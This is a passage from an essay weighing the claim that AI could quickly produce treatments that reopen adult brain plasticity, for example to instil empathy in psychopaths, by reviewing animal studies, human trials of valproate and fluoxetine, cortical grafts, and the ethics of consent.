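More surprisingly, psychedelic drugs can restore a kind of learning that mice normally lose as adults. Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, housed mice with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another. Young mice learn to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adults normally don't. Two days after a single dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine, groups of 9 to 18 adult mice learned the preference, while mice given salt water did not. In earlier work, MDMA had the same effect but cocaine did not. The table compares how long each drug's mental effects last in people with how long after a dose adult mice could still learn the preference.

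| Drug | Effects in people | Window in mice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ketamine | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Open at 2 days, closed at 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | Open at 2 weeks, closed at 3 |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | Open at 2 weeks, closed at 4 |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | Open at 3 weeks, closed at 4 |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | Still open at 4 weeks |

The drugs restored one circuit's ability to change in response to the hormone oxytocin, rather than making the whole brain more changeable, and they left the neurons' ordinary activity about the same. The drug treatment is closer to what Amodei wants than the enzyme is, because it involves social learning and needs no surgery. However, the mice were healthy, and learning to like a type of bedding is very different from acquiring empathy.

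Researchers have found several other ways to restore plasticity in the visual cortex of adult animals, including transplants of immature cells, more stimulating cages and the antidepressant fluoxetine. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* describes a drug-free method, in which animals are kept in complete darkness and then returned to light. This makes the visual cortex plastic again and has helped animals recover from severe amblyopia. The field evidently has plenty of ideas that work in animals.

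### Trials in people

Absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference, is a convenient test in people because adults rarely acquire it. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in 24 young men with little or no musical training. Each took either a placebo or valproate, an epilepsy drug that loosens the packing of DNA and so may release another brake. After a week on the capsules, they spent about ten minutes a day for seven days learning to match six notes to six people's names. They were then tested on 18 notes, where guessing would give three correct answers on average. The 11 men on valproate with usable results averaged 5.09 correct answers, and the 12 on placebo averaged 3.50.

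Eighteen of the men later swapped treatments and learned a new set of notes. This time those on valproate averaged 2.75 and those on placebo 3.33, both no better than guessing. The researchers had warned that the first set of names might interfere with learning the second. That could explain the failure, but the first result could also have been luck. Even in the first round, the men on valproate got only 28% correct. The team reports that people with absolute pitch score 70% to 99% on such tasks, and people without it score 10% to 40%.

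The window for absolute pitch may also never have fully closed. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* points out that the case for a critical period rests largely on the failure of earlier attempts to teach adults. In Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, 12 musicians trained for eight weeks without drugs and learned to name an average of about seven of the 12 notes with at least 90% accuracy. Being musicians gave them an advantage, but with better training they got much further than the men given valproate in the earlier study.

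Amblyopia is a more important test because it has a clear treatment goal. Fluoxetine had restored vision in adult rats with the condition, so Huttunen, Palva and colleagues tested it in people (*Fluoxetine does not enhance the effect of perceptual learning on visual function*, 2018). They gave 22 adults the drug for ten weeks and 20 others a placebo. Everyone wore a patch and played computer games designed to train the weak eye. Vision improved by 1.7 lines on an eye chart with fluoxetine and 1.9 lines with placebo. The confidence interval rules out a drug benefit of more than about 0.6 of a line. The training may have caused the improvement in both groups, but there was no untrained group for comparison, and all but one of the patients had needed new glasses before the trial.

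Other trials of fluoxetine have been more positive. *Treatment strategies for amblyopia in adults* describes one in which patients who took it for three months while patching gained two lines, compared with 0.8 on placebo. Another trial it describes also found a benefit, in people aged 10 to 40. Perhaps the drug adds something to patching but nothing to more intensive training. The evidence for related approaches is thin. Lagas, Black and colleagues (2019) randomised only seven people to test a similar antidepressant in *The Effect of Combined Patching and Citalopram on Visual Acuity in Adults*. In *Durable recovery from amblyopia with donepezil*, a pilot study of a dementia drug, patients gained 1.2 lines, but they all knew they were taking the drug and there was no placebo group.

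### Replacing brain tissue

A more drastic approach is to put new tissue into the brain. In 2022, Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford transplanted small balls of lab-grown human cortex into newborn rats. The human neurons connected to the rats' brains and responded when the researchers moved the animals' whiskers. Adults are a harder test because newborn brains are still forming their connections. In 2023, a team led by Isaac Chen at the University of Pennsylvania described transplanting similar tissue into the injured visual cortex of adult rats. The team reported that the tissue could survive there and that some of its neurons responded to what the rats saw, but did not show that the rats saw any better.

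The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research for the US government, has a programme called Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue, or FRONT. It aims to develop grafts for adults who have lost part of their cortex to a stroke, an injury or a degenerative disease. The programme's manager, the biologist Jean Hébert, has argued that surgeons could one day replace an ageing brain bit by bit, slowly enough for the remaining tissue to take over each part's functions before they remove it. The programme is still developing the grafts, and no one has yet shown that a cortical graft can restore a lost ability in a person.

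Transplants for Parkinson's disease are further along. In 2025, researchers reported on 12 patients who had received lab-grown cells that make dopamine. The cells appeared to survive for 18 months and caused no serious side effects. But these cells mainly have to supply missing dopamine, while new cortex would have to join a circuit and then learn its function.

Even a successful FRONT would be hard to apply to psychopathy. Unlike a stroke, psychopathy leaves no gap in the brain for a surgeon to fill, so the surgeon would first have to remove working tissue without knowing which tissue was at fault.

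### What each step is waiting for

Finding the circuit is limited mostly by measurement. Each small cube of an ordinary brain scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex with about 150 million connections. AI already helps a lot with this kind of analysis, since software did most of the tracing, which would have been infeasible by hand. But the team had to slice up tissue that a surgeon had removed from a patient, so the method can't map a living person's whole brain or compare the same tissue before and after treatment. Amodei mentions proposals for molecules that would record neurons' activity like a ticker tape. A sufficiently capable AI might make such a tool work, but the tool would still need testing in animals and then in people.

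His claim is strongest for designing the intervention, the step that depends most on ideas. LSD and ketamine had been around for decades before anyone tested whether they reopen this window in mice, and the basic test needs little more than cages and bedding. That fits his criteria for high returns, since somebody could have made the discovery much earlier without a huge budget. An AI that knew the literature on both psychedelics and critical periods might well have suggested it. It could also design drugs that release one brake in one type of cell.

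Delivering the treatment requires both engineering and regulatory approval. In the cats, each injection of the enzyme affected tissue up to about 1.5 mm away, a sphere of roughly 14 cubic millimetres. Treating one cubic centimetre of human cortex the same way would take at least 70 injections. A pill would avoid injections but reach the whole brain, including circuits that nobody wants to change. Intelligence should help design a better carrier, which could solve this problem, but regulators would want long safety studies before allowing its use on a healthy part of the brain.

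Training the changed brain requires both new ideas and time for the brain to learn. An eye doctor knows what the weak eye should learn to see, but it is much less clear what a man of 40 would have to experience to develop empathy, or whether he could develop it in the few weeks that a drug keeps the window open. Children take years to learn how to treat other people. An AI that coached a patient every day could provide far more practice than a weekly therapist, but the patient would still learn at a human pace.

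Following the patient mostly means waiting. A psychopath may be good at convincing an interviewer that he has changed, so researchers would need to watch his behavior for years. Suppose each attempt takes six months of training and two years of follow-up, and each depends on the results of the last. Amodei's 5 to 10 years would then allow two to four attempts, even if AI did everything else instantly. Running several variants in parallel would help, and a validated surrogate endpoint could shorten the wait.

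### Consent, and who decides what counts as a defect

Amodei notes that the average psychopath probably has few economic prospects and poor impulse control, and spends a good deal of time in prison. Prisoners are difficult to recruit because they may agree to almost anything that could get them out sooner. US rules for government-funded research therefore require assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part. That is awkward for a treatment meant to make people less dangerous, because a board would have good reason to want to know whether it worked. Someone with a severe intellectual disability may be unable to consent, so a guardian would have to decide whether to permanently alter the person's mind.

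Consent is also complicated when a treatment changes what the patient cares about. A man without empathy may see no reason to want it. After treatment, he might be grateful, or overwhelmed by guilt about what he did before. His gratitude wouldn't fully settle whether the treatment was right, because changing his values could also change his opinion of the treatment.

Personality can also change unexpectedly. Pieperhoff and colleagues cite reports of patients who became more aggressive or impulsive after surgeons implanted electrodes in a small region deep in the brain. Doctors can turn an electrode down, but they can't easily undo months of learning or remove a graft that has formed connections with the brain. The rat experiments show the same risk in a simpler form, since dissolving the nets allowed the adult cortex to respond less to a healthy eye.

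Doctors have a bad record of deciding whose brains need changing. Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949 for the operation that became known as lobotomy, and surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of people, often without meaningful consent. In the 1960s and 1970s, West German surgeons destroyed part of the hypothalamus in men they considered sexually deviant, some of whom were simply gay. Psychopathy is different because it often harms other people, so society has an interest in treating it. But a callous person who has committed no crime may not want treatment, and some disabled people regard their condition as part of who they are.

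The weak brain evidence also matters here. Jalava and colleagues found that the 15 reviews that made recommendations for courts and prisons all presented psychopathy as biologically based, and only about 5% of the results they cited were null. Other researchers have already suggested drugs or neurosurgery for psychopaths. A prisoner who agreed to an operation based on those reviews would not have been properly informed. AI could read the original studies and correct the reviews in an afternoon, but it couldn't decide for everyone how much empathy a person should have.

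### Hard for people, or hard for anyone

The best argument for Amodei's view is that human researchers may be failing because the brain is too complicated for them. They have tried one drug or enzyme at a time, often because it was already available. An AI system that understood how all the brakes interact might find a combination that nobody would think of, and might work out in advance why a treatment that works in rats would fail in people. The disappointing trials can't rule this out, since they show only what people have managed so far.

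But ideas don't seem to be the main shortage, because two good ones worked in rats but have not worked reliably in other species. The enzyme largely failed in cats, and trials of fluoxetine in people still give conflicting results. Researchers had a clear hypothesis and a well-understood circuit for both, but they lacked an animal model with good predictive validity. For psychopathy they also lack a well-understood circuit, a training method and a quick way to tell whether the patient has improved. More intelligence would help with all of these, but it can't replace the measurements or the years of follow-up.

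The evidence therefore supports the view that intelligence has high returns for inventing ways to make the brain plastic, but much lower returns, at least over 5 to 10 years, for turning them into a treatment that restructures an adult's personality. Rett syndrome is a more promising target than psychopathy because its cause is known and adult mice can recover from it. Amblyopia would be a good early test of Amodei's optimism because doctors know which eye is weak, how to train it and how to measure the result within weeks. If AI can't design a drug that clearly improves on training alone for amblyopia, it is unlikely to produce a treatment that gives psychopaths empathy soon.
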